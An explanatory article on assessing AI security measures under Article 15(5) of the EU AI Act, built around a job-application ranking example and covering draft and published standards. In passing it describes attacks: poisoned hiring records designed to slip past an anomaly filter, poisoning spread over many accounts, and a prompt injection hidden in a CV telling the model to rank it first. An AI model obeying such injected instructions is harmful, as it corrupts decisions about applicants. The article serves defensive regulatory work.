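# How to judge whether a security measure adequately protects an AI system

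## What is being judged, and under which law

An AI system built on machine learning gets its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and this creates extra ways to attack it. Someone can plant false examples in the training data, or craft an input that makes the finished model produce a wrong output. Developers respond with security measures such as data filters, monitoring and limits on access. No measure stops every attack, so anyone who has to approve or rely on such a system needs a way to decide when a measure is good enough. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the developers of certain systems to protect them to an "appropriate" degree, and standards bodies are now writing criteria for checking whether they have done so.

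Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Every few months it retrains its model on records of past applications and hiring decisions, which its customers upload. The company knows that a customer could upload fake records, and it tells an assessor that a filter protects the model by removing suspicious records before training. As proof, it offers a trial in which the filter caught 95% of the fakes. The assessor must decide whether this is enough to show that the filter adequately protects the model.

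The 95% figure isn't enough to show that the filter protects the system adequately. If an attacker uploads 2,000 fake records, a filter with that performance lets about 100 through, which might be harmless among ten million genuine records but enough to do damage among twenty thousand. The company also wrote the fakes for its own trial, and an attacker who had studied the filter would write different ones. Employers and applicants care about the rankings, which the figure doesn't measure.

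### Six terms and one example

A measure, commonly called a "security control", is any technical or organisational step to protect a system. In the example, the measure is the filter.

The AI Act does not define "vulnerability", the weakness that the measure addresses. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) use the definition from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the American catalogue of known security flaws. It defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ranking model has such a weakness because it learns from records that strangers can write.

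A threat is anything that could cause damage through the weakness. Here it might be a training firm that opens a customer account and uploads fake records in which everyone with the firm's certificate got the job. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a threat more broadly, as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm systems or people, including accidents. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act divides this concept between two provisions. Article 15(4) covers errors and faults under "robustness", and Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Only deliberate attacks matter for the filter.

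The law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). For the ranking software, risk combines how likely such an upload is with how badly it would harm the applicants who lose interviews because of it.

A goal is what the measure should achieve against one vulnerability. For the filter, the goal could be that no single customer's records noticeably change how the model ranks other customers' applicants. A criterion is a statement that the assessor checks against the evidence to decide whether the company has reached the goal. One criterion could be that when an attacker who knows how the filter works has supplied 1% of the training records, holding the certificate lifts no test application by more than three places in a list of a hundred. The threshold here is three places, though these numbers are invented. For this criterion,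 the company's 95% is evidence about an intermediate step. The company would still have to train a model on data that contains the surviving fakes and look at the rankings.

Many weaknesses of an AI system are not specific to AI. If a thief guesses an administrator's password and edits the rankings, the weakness lies in the login page. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment to identify AI-specific vulnerabilities. The assessor imagines replacing the AI model with a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by human experts, and asks whether the vulnerability disappears. If so, the vulnerability is AI-specific. Vulnerability to fake training records is clearly AI-specific, since hand-written rules do not learn from records, while the weak password would remain a problem. The test is harder to apply when an applicant hides a block of keywords in white text, which may fool a trained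 model but would also fool a crude hand-written rule that counts keywords. The answer then depends on which replacement the assessor imagines, so the test works better as a first sorting than as a definition.

### What Article 15(5) covers

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, for which the Act sets its most detailed technical duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The ranking software is therefore high-risk too.

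The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text of paragraph 5, which has three sentences. The first requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The second requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The third requires the solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five classes of attack. Because this list covers more than prevention, a measure that only raises an alarm after an attack, or helps the provider undo the damage, also counts towards the duty.

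Data poisoning, the first class of attack, manipulates the training data set. The training firm's fake hiring records are an example. The attacker never touches the model, which is harmed when the company trains it on the manipulated data.

The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean manipulating pre-trained components that a developer uses in training. For example, an attacker might train a hidden preference into a language model in a public repository, and a company might then build its ranking model on it. Nolte and colleagues describe model poisoning more broadly, as manipulation of the trained model itself, so an assessor should first find out which meaning a provider intends when it makes a claim about model poisoning.

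Adversarial examples, or model evasion, are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. In the classic case, the attacker changes a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier assigns the wrong label. The attack does not change the model or its training data.

Confidentiality attacks extract information about the training data or the model. Somebody might query the ranking software thousands of times to find out whether a particular person's application was among the training records, or to build a copy of the model from its answers. Such an attack need not alter the system's use, outputs or performance, so it falls clearly within the duty only because of the third sentence of the paragraph.

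Unlike the other items in the list, "model flaws" has no settled counterpart in machine-learning research. Nolte and colleagues note that the term could mean ordinary coding errors or something wider, and they argue that it should mean flaws that make it possible to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. Even on that reading, the category is too open-ended for anyone to test against until the provider names a specific flaw.

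Prompt injection is not listed in Article 15(5), although it is among the most familiar attacks on systems that use language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model handles, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells the model to rank that CV first. The attack fits most naturally under the Article's category of inputs that cause the model to make a mistake. The Article's list is not exhaustive in any case, so a provider cannot dismiss a known attack just because it is not on the list. Nolte and colleagues also treat jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety limits, as a matter of cybersecurity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives assessors a fuller vocabulary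 for attacks and mitigations.

Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures" for robustness, but Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15(5) also requires providers to take organisational measures. One such measure, vetting new customers before they can upload data, may do more against poisoning than any filter. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, covers both kinds of measure, according to the scope statement in iTeh's catalogue entry.

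### How much protection is "appropriate"

The Act does not require a system to withstand every attack. Nolte and colleagues argue that it could not sensibly do so, because nobody can anticipate all possible attacks, and complete protection is unattainable even against a known attack, since attackers keep adapting to defences. The Act's risk management provisions accordingly allow some risk to remain, provided that it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues add that judging what is appropriate requires considering the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, both of which come from Article 8(1).

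They also note that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a slightly lower standard for security. They explain that a provider has more control over its own errors than over what attackers do. This is an inference from the wording, and the practical difference may be small.

Whether a security measure is adequate therefore depends on what the AI system is used for. The same filter, with the same test results, could be adequate for software that suggests job advertisements but inadequate for software that decides who gets an interview.

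Assessors must also decide whether to judge each component or the system as a whole. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component (training data, pre-trained parts, model, inputs), from which the assessor then derives a result for the whole system. In the 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) instead expect security objectives to apply mainly at the system level, especially where measures for a single component cannot be perfectly effective. In the hiring example, the first reading requires an assessment of the filter itself. Under the second, a mediocre filter may pass if the company also compares each newly trained model with the previous one and holds back any release whose rankings have shifted oddly. The two views are compatible in that an assessor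 needs component results to reason about the system, but they differ on whether one weak component is enough to fail the whole. The JRC's position on this seems more workable, because every component is weak against some attack.

### Conformity assessment and the presumption of conformity

Under the AI Act, conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which include Article 15. The provider must meet these requirements. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Depending on the case, the assessment is carried out by the provider or by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a state has designated for the task. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide*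 (2025) describes conformity assessment as a key part of demonstrating compliance with product safety legislation, from which the AI Act also takes much else.

The EU AI Act adopts an existing division of labour between legislators and engineers. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU has followed a "New Approach" since 1985, under which legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail. "Appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" is an essential requirement in this sense, and the legislators deliberately left it general.

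The detail comes from harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations draft at the European Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to draft standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee JTC 21 does the work. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas for these standards, including cybersecurity. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

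That reference creates a legal presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system that conforms to the standard also meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show themselves that their measures meet the requirements.

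The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page. If a standard covered poisoned data thoroughly but did not address confidentiality attacks, a provider who followed it would get no presumption about leaks. To show what each of these standards covers, the Commission plans to add an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements.

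So far this process has produced no harmonised standard for Article 15. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers quality management, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17. It can help the hiring company show that its development process is orderly, but it creates no presumption that the filter works. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, lists the remaining standards as still in development.

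### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties themselves now start later, partly because the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those obligations. Its recitals give the delayed standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons.

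The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices and toys, that fall under the sectoral laws in Annex I. The entry for artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows the same two dates for the cybersecurity duty. The company with the ranking software has to comply from 2 December 2027.

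The legislators did not change the wording of Article 15, so analyses of it from before the amendment still hold, but they did change some of the rules on when and how it applies. A high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For products under certain sectoral laws, the Commission may limit the application of Article 15 where those laws already give equal or better protection. A new paragraph in Article 42 confirms that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

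### Why not a fixed test

The standards bodies do not simply prescribe a test for AI security measures, although cars and kettles are certified that way. In a crash test, a laboratory drives the car into a barrier of a set design at a set speed, and the readings from the dummies must stay below set limits. In an electrical safety test, a technician applies a set voltage to an appliance for a set time and checks that the insulation holds. This approach, called test-by-test certification, puts every product in a class through the same procedure with the same pass mark. Two laboratories should therefore reach the same result, buyers can compare products, and the manufacturer cannot pick a test that suits its own design.

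Crash testing works because both the cars and the hazard are stable. Cars are similar enough to test against the same barrier, a passenger's ribs break under about the same force in any of them, and the barrier does not adapt to exploit a car's weaknesses.

AI systems don't meet these conditions. A test that alters pixels may suit a surgical robot's camera, but software that reads CVs needs a different test, such as one with fake hiring records. Even technically similar systems may have such different uses that one pass mark would be too lax for one and needlessly strict for the other. Attackers pose the worst problem, because they can read a published test with fixed inputs and avoid what it covers. Developers can also train against such a test, deliberately or not. A system could therefore keep passing for years while its actual protection weakened.

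The JRC researchers reach a similar conclusion about standard-setting. They write that new threats and countermeasures constantly emerge, and that standards cannot mandate concrete security measures in advance for every AI system. Standards can, however, define specific security objectives and set out how providers should verify them through testing. The standard sets the rules for choosing a test, and the provider selects the test that suits its own system.

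That freedom lets a provider choose a convenient measure, which a car maker facing a fixed barrier cannot do. Nolte and colleagues describe how this could happen with robustness, which researchers usually measure as the gap between a model's accuracy on clean data and on disturbed data. A model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. They compare this with "fairness hacking", the selection of favourable metrics that other researchers have documented in work on discrimination.

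As a partial answer, the JRC brief calls for standards that require a provider's accuracy metrics and thresholds to be "demonstrably appropriate", with evidence for the choice. It also calls for explicit criteria both for carrying out each requirement and for assessing compliance, and warns that many abstract or open-ended requirements would be highly counterproductive. The hiring company would then have to justify its thresholds of 1% poisoned records and three places in the ranking, as well as meet them. Assessment against goals depends on precise criteria, because vague ones lose the comparability of the crash test and offer very little in return.

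## Writing a criterion that an assessor can check

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871, sets out how CEN and CENELEC should write such criteria. Annex II requires the drafters to provide "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance" where applicable. The decision replaced the Commission's May 2023 request so that the two bodies would work from the final text of the AI Act.

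For each requirement, the committee has to write both a criterion and a procedure for checking it. The procedure for the ranking software's limit of three places would specify how to make the fake records, how often to retrain the model and which applications to rank. Without a procedure, two laboratories could run different experiments on the same software and both honestly report that they had checked the criterion.

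The request's brief passage on cybersecurity requires the standards to cover every element of Article 15(5) and take account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. The passage on accuracy also requires the drafters to make providers select, declare, measure and validate their metrics. The cybersecurity passage has no equivalent requirement, so the committee has to work out what form a security criterion should take.

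### Technology neutrality and the state of the art

A recital of the request describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". A technology-neutral criterion does not favour one technical method over another that does the same job. If the goal is to keep fake hiring records from distorting the rankings, the criterion should allow a filter, a check on new customers or a limit on how many records each customer can contribute.

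A decision's recitals explain it but do not bind as its annexes do, and Annex II is less restrictive. It allows "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications, so a committee could name a particular technique without breaching the request. It also requires standards to cover at least a range of technical options that the manufacturer can assess in light of the system's purpose. Together, these passages encourage drafters to leave providers a choice, but they don't rule out naming a technique where there is a good reason to.

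Neutrality also has limits. A criterion about training records doesn't apply to a system of hand-written rules, and one about prompt injection only makes sense for models that take in text. The JRC researchers therefore expect general requirements to come with additional ones for particular types of system, such as computer vision or language processing.

The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research, so the hiring company need not adopt a defence that a university group published last month.

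Attackers can use an attack published last month, though. If a committee applied the definition to attacks as well as defences, assessors would test current systems against old attacks. It makes more sense to hold providers to established measures but test them against the most recent attacks possible. The request does not make this distinction, so the drafters would have to add it.

### The general drafting rules

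CEN and CENELEC committees also write standards under a modified version of Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rulebook of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under its performance principle, standards should describe, whenever possible, what a product must achieve and not how the manufacturer should build it. In the rulebook's example, a standard for a table should set criteria for stability and strength instead of requiring four wooden legs.

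The verifiability principle restricts a standard to requirements that someone can verify, so the rulebook excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Adequately protected against data poisoning" would fail for the same reason. That phrase can state the purpose of the whole assessment, but the drafters have to replace it with something checkable before it can serve as a requirement.

These principles can conflict. Anyone can count a table's wooden legs, but testing its strength takes equipment and destroys tables. Similarly, an assessor can confirm in minutes that a company has installed a filter, but has to retrain the model, perhaps many times, to learn what effect the filter has.

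Under the rulebook, drafters also may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee does not count as a substitute. This rule suits security well because nobody has a quick test for whether today's filter will still stop attackers in three years. A criterion can therefore cover how the filter performs now and when the provider must retest it, but not how long the protection will last.

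ISO/IEC 17007, a guide to writing standards for use in conformity assessment, advises drafters to keep the requirements on a product separate from the rules on who assesses it. A provider checking its own system and a notified body checking someone else's can then use the same criterion. The Commission's request covers both situations.

### Three senses of "objective"

People call criteria "objective" in at least three senses, and a criterion can be objective in one sense but not the others.

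In one sense, a criterion is checkable if two competent assessors who look at the same evidence reach the same verdict. They would probably agree on whether the company ran its filter before every retraining this year, but they might well disagree on whether the filter is "robust".

Another is inspectability, which means that the evidence exists in a form that someone other than the provider can examine, such as log files, test data or a copy of the model. An engineer's memory that the filter did well in trials does not count.

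A criterion is valid if systems that meet it are harder to attack than systems that don't. The term comes from psychological testing, where a questionnaire can give a person the same score every time without measuring the trait it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a standard requires the provider to scan every training record with an anomaly filter, which scores how unusual each record looks, and to delete those above a fixed score. The hiring company's logs show that it scanned all 400,000 new records and deleted the 1,130 that scored above the limit. Assessors can inspect these logs, and any two would read them the same way. However, the training firm from the earlier example made its fakes by copying genuine records of successful applicants and adding its own certificate. Each fake looks ordinary by itself, and the filter scores each record separately, so it misses the odd pattern across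 several hundred records. The company meets the criterion, but its next model still favours people who hold the certificate.

A criterion can also describe roughly the right goal but be too vague to check. "A skilled attacker would find it impractical to shift the rankings" is close to what applicants need, but assessors would keep disagreeing about whether a system meets it. Drafters who add detail to settle such disagreements often tie the criterion to something that is easy to observe but only loosely related to protection.

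Read in the ordinary way, "objectively verifiable" means that assessors can inspect whether a criterion is met and agree on the result. The requirement that the criterion be valid, meaning that it measures security, comes from another passage of Annex II, under which specifications need an appropriate level of detail "to ensure compliance with the essential requirements". A committee could test a criterion's validity before adopting it by having the same people attack some systems that pass and some that fail. If the attackers did equally well against both groups, the criterion would be measuring something other than security.

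### One requirement in four wordings

Drafters can write a requirement against data poisoning in several ways. These four wordings are illustrations for the ranking software, not quotations from any standard, and two of them build on its earlier criterion and goal:

- Named technique: "Before each retraining, the provider shall run an anomaly filter on all new training records."
- Process: "Before each retraining, the provider shall identify how outsiders could insert false records, choose measures against this and record its reasons."
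- Measured performance: "When an attacker who knows the measures supplies 1% of the training records, the feature that the attacker promotes shall lift no test application by more than three places in a list of a hundred."
- Goal with required evidence: "No customer's records shall noticeably change how the model ranks other customers' applicants. The provider shall define 'noticeably' for the intended use, justify the definition, and show that it has met the goal through tests on the finished model, including attacks designed to get round its measures."

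An assessor could check the named technique in an afternoon by reading the code and the logs. Small companies may like this wording because it specifies exactly what to install. But it doesn't cover the certificate fakes, and it can hinder better measures. A company that confirmed every hiring record with the employer by telephone would still have to run the filter.

Even a respected technique can introduce a new weakness. *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists federated learning as a protective measure. In federated learning, several parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. OWASP notes that this lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk of some of it leaking. A standard that required federated learning would impose this trade-off on every provider, including those for whom it would do more harm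 than good.

A named technique also becomes outdated. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on attacks against AI systems, began in 2022, and the standard was published in October 2026. A technique that a committee picked at the start of such a project would be four years old before any assessor checked for it, and attackers would have had that time to study it.

A criterion should sometimes name a specific technique. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of the EU's three official standards organisations, requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The technique is mature, and an assessor can recompute the fingerprint in seconds. However, a matching hash shows only that nobody has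 changed the component since the developer released it, so a model poisoned before release would pass.

Under the process wording, the assessor reads documents, checks their dates and interviews staff. These checks may establish little. HITRUST, an American certification organisation, has drafted a requirement on cleaning data sets under which the assessor, for the policy part of the assessment, validates the existence of "a written or undocumented policy". A process wording hardly ever goes out of date, because it names no particular attack or defence, and a provider that follows it in earnest will notice new threats. However, a provider can produce the same documents while following the process half-heartedly. Even a provider that follows it sincerely may choose a weak filter.

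The measured-performance wording is much closer to what matters. The assessor, or a laboratory, plants records in the training data, retrains the model and compares the rankings. The result depends heavily on the tester's skill, because a company that fails when the tester copies successful applicants and adds a certificate may pass when the tester tries only crude fakes. The wording also limits only how far an application can rise, so a firm that used fake records to push a rival's graduates down the list would not breach it unless other applications rose too far as a result. The wording still applies if the defence changes, but the figures may need revising. If uploading records became easier, for example, an attacker might control 5% of them, and the 1% would have to change.

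The goal with required evidence gives the company the most freedom. With or without a filter, the company could check new customers, cap each customer's share of the training data and compare every new model with the last one before release. The assessor has more to do, because they must judge whether the company's definition of "noticeably" is reasonable and whether its test attacks were a serious attempt. Two assessors could disagree on either point. The goal should last as long as the software's purpose does, because an applicant's interest in a fair ranking doesn't depend on the technique. But the company has to renew the evidence when the model or the known attacks change.

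A goal can also fail to cover a form of attack. This one refers to "no customer's records", so a training firm that opened twelve accounts could keep each one below the limit and still shift the rankings with all twelve combined. The performance wording covers this case because it is based on the attacker's share of the data, not the number of accounts. The drafters would have to change the goal to "no outsider, through any number of accounts".

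The wordings work better in combination than alone. A standard could set the goal, require a performance test as part of the evidence, require a process to keep that evidence current, and list techniques as non-binding examples. This is also the most work for the provider, who has to do nearly everything the separate wordings would require.

### How three published standards treat poisoned data

The rule on hashes is in ETSI's standard EN 304 223, whose current edition, V2.1.1, dates from December 2025. The standard contains 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to end of life (ETSI, 2026). The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity. In ETSI's drafting, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

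ETSI's provisions on poisoned data use several of the wordings above. Some describe a process: developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems, and their threat modelling should address data poisoning. They shall also apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This is closer to naming a technique, but the term is loose. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning that removes errors, inconsistencies and malicious content, and does not set a level of success. The hiring company could cite its filter under this provision whether the filter caught 95% of fake records or 5%.

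The provision on public training data is more precise. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website was serving poisoned data in March, the developer can look up whether it collected anything from that site then. An assessor can easily check such records, and they serve their stated purpose of tracing an attack rather than stopping it. But the provision covers only publicly available sources. For records that customers upload, the hiring company would find only a general recommendation to document where training data comes from.

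EN 304 223 also sets a goal without specifying the evidence needed to show that it has been met. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI's definitions count data poisoning as one of these. No system could meet this requirement if it were read literally. ETSI recognises elsewhere in the document that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after operators have applied their measures. Each assessor would have to choose their own weaker reading, and these readings might differ.

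ETSI plans to fill such gaps with a companion specification, TS 104 216, on assessing conformance with EN 304 223. It does not seem to have been published yet. In January 2026, the British trade association techUK described it as still in development in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, does not list it either, although the page shows only four documents.

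Two other ETSI documents cover related topics, but neither specifies when the checks and sanitisation under EN 304 223 are good enough. *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) contains criteria for safeguards against the exploitation of machine-learning models and a clause on how to assess them. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a specification for collecting evidence continuously while a system is in use. According to ETSI, it defines how to turn high-level requirements into "actionable assessment criteria".

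ISO/IEC (2026) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats and detect and mitigate them. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary by an information-security consultancy, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning. The advice covers what each attack is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it.

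This is guidance, so the hiring company can learn from it, but an assessor cannot use it to pass or fail the company. The JRC brief says that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's request, a clause that merely refers to another standard cannot be claimed to cover the legal requirement, so the European drafters can borrow the international standard's content but have to write the requirement themselves.

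IsecT also observes that ISO/IEC 27090 addresses threats that concern the owner of an AI system more than its users or third parties. This affects what counts as damage for the ranking software, because the owner may worry about losing customers while an applicant worries about missing out on an interview.

The third document, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, is closest in form to a checklist. The current stable edition, 1.0, contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, the first of which covers the integrity and traceability of training data. OWASP says every requirement should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable".

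The sample requirement on the project's main page covers the credentials, such as digital keys, that identify AI agents: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Assessors could inspect both the schedule and the credentials, and they would agree on whether the requirement was met. But changing the credentials once every ten years would meet it. A similar requirement for training data, such as "verify that the provider scans new records on a defined schedule", would have the same weakness, because it would establish that scanning takes place but not that it stops anyone.

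OWASP partly makes up for this by assigning each requirement to one of three levels. It recommends the second level for systems that make consequential decisions, which would include ranking job applicants, and the third for settings that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. A separate wiki also helps by giving the threat behind each requirement, concrete audit steps, the evidence to collect and known gaps. Of the three standards, OWASP's comes closest to pairing criteria with methods as the Commission does. But OWASP deliberately leaves out any method for assessing risk, so the company would still need another basis for deciding how much protection its applicants need.

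### Who decides what is enough

The JRC researchers argue that standards should set objectives where they cannot mandate measures. They apply this reasoning to risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as well as cybersecurity. On logging, they accept that a standard cannot list every event that every system should record, but they say it can set a minimum, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions, and rules for choosing the rest.

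For cybersecurity, the brief recommends that standards require a security risk assessment and a plan for mitigating the risks. For risk management in general, it adds that providers should demonstrate through testing that their measures work, using suitable metrics and thresholds. The brief gives its authors' views rather than an official position of the Commission, though the 2025 request is compatible with it.

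A standard on poisoning could follow the logging example. It could let the hiring company choose its own measures but require every provider to test them against a minimum set of attackers, including one who knows the measures and one who controls several accounts, to which the company could add others.

Critics of goal-based standards object that open wording leaves the decision to the provider. Under one provision of EN 304 223, for example, operators choose their measures on the basis of several considerations, "including the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company that runs its own ranking software could conclude that an occasional distorted ranking would cost it less than checking every new customer, and so decide against the checks. The applicants would bear most of the harm, but their tolerance for risk would not be considered. The JRC researchers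 similarly complain that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The problem is worse where the provider also carries out the assessment, since it then judges itself against a threshold it set.

This objection holds for words like "proportionate" and "appropriate" when nothing else in the standard limits them. It is weaker against a goal with required evidence, because the standard can specify whose interests count, which attackers the provider must test against and what the provider must document. The provider still picks some of the numbers, but the standard can require it to record them, with reasons, before it runs the tests, so that it cannot adjust the pass mark to fit the result. A market surveillance authority can then dispute a specific figure. Naming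 a technique in the standard would only move the discretion to the committee, which would exercise it years earlier and without knowing the system.

The reply depends on somebody competent reading the provider's reasons, and it does little about cost. A company with ten employees may be able to install a filter but not to design attacks against its own model. The European Commission has told the drafters to consider the costs of small and medium-sized enterprises, and it also suggests that standards include guidance on how to assess and implement the technical options. A small provider could then start from a known solution and concentrate on showing that it suits its own case. The draft European standard prEN 18282 has to strike this balance for Article 15(5). BSI, the British standards body, released it for comment on 7 May 2026 as *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications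 for AI Systems* (2026).

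## Going from circumstances to measures in the draft European standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), starts with a description of the system and its surroundings, then covers weaknesses, threats and risks, and then measures, tests and documentation. According to its scope statement, the draft will provide "objective criteria to enable decisions" about whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". With such criteria, an assessor could judge the hiring company's filter.

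Anyone can read the draft's contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions for free. The requirements are in the full text, which costs at least €149.80 from the German standards body, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A heading shows what a clause covers but not how strict it is, so the steps the hiring company takes below are illustrations, not requirements of the draft.

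### Who wrote the draft and how far it has got

Working Group 5 of JTC 21 wrote the draft, and Danish Standards provides the secretariat. European Commission representatives attend the working groups' meetings but do not help with drafting. According to DIN, the project began on 2 October 2024. Some of the draft's content came from OWASP. In *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), working group member Rob van der Veer told OWASP's board that the organization's AI Exchange project had contributed its security framework. By then the working group had approved an earlier version, which went to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025.

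The public had to wait another fifteen months. CEN and CENELEC were due to submit the draft to the enquiry, the stage for public comment and a vote by their national members, by 27 August 2025. They submitted it on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to the CEN-CENELEC project data in iTeh's catalogue. A presentation published by the Council of the EU describes the AI standards in general as highly complex and the first of their kind, and gives August 2026 as the revised deadline for adopting them. This standard has missed that deadline too.

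To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Their announcement, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), did not name the drafts. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that they also allowed publication without the usual final vote if the enquiry vote is positive. CEN and CENELEC would then postpone dealing with comments from the enquiry until the next version. The first edition might therefore still contain a criterion that somebody had criticised in the summer of 2026 as too vague to check.

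The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July 2026, and DIN took them until 15 July. The catalogue gives no result for the vote. It still shows the draft at the enquiry stage and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as already published and prEN 18282 as under development.

The January forecast looks realistic compared with the timeline of EN 18286, the quality management standard. Its enquiry opened in the autumn of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, about three months before the Official Journal cited it. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain legal effect around April 2027, more than seven months before the hiring company's duties begin. This estimate assumes that the vote was positive and that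 the Commission has no objections, though the Commission will probably find more to object to in a standard on attacks than in one on management processes.

Outsiders have had little chance to follow this process. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

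### Circumstances and assets

Clause 6 follows a general clause on the provider's cybersecurity framework and deals with "relevant circumstances", a phrase from Article 15(5). The draft defines circumstances as situational, short-term conditions, inside or outside the system, that enable or shape a risk. It uses "environment" for the structural and long-term factors that influence security.

For the hiring company, open registration for customers and retraining every few months are part of the environment, while a rush of forty new accounts in the week before a retraining is a circumstance. The distinction can help, because a filter that works well in an ordinary month may be inadequate in that week. But if the definition is taken literally, the company could leave open registration out of its relevant circumstances, even though it does more than anything else to make poisoning possible.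 The Act does not define "circumstances" so narrowly, and the company would be wise to describe both the environment and the circumstances.

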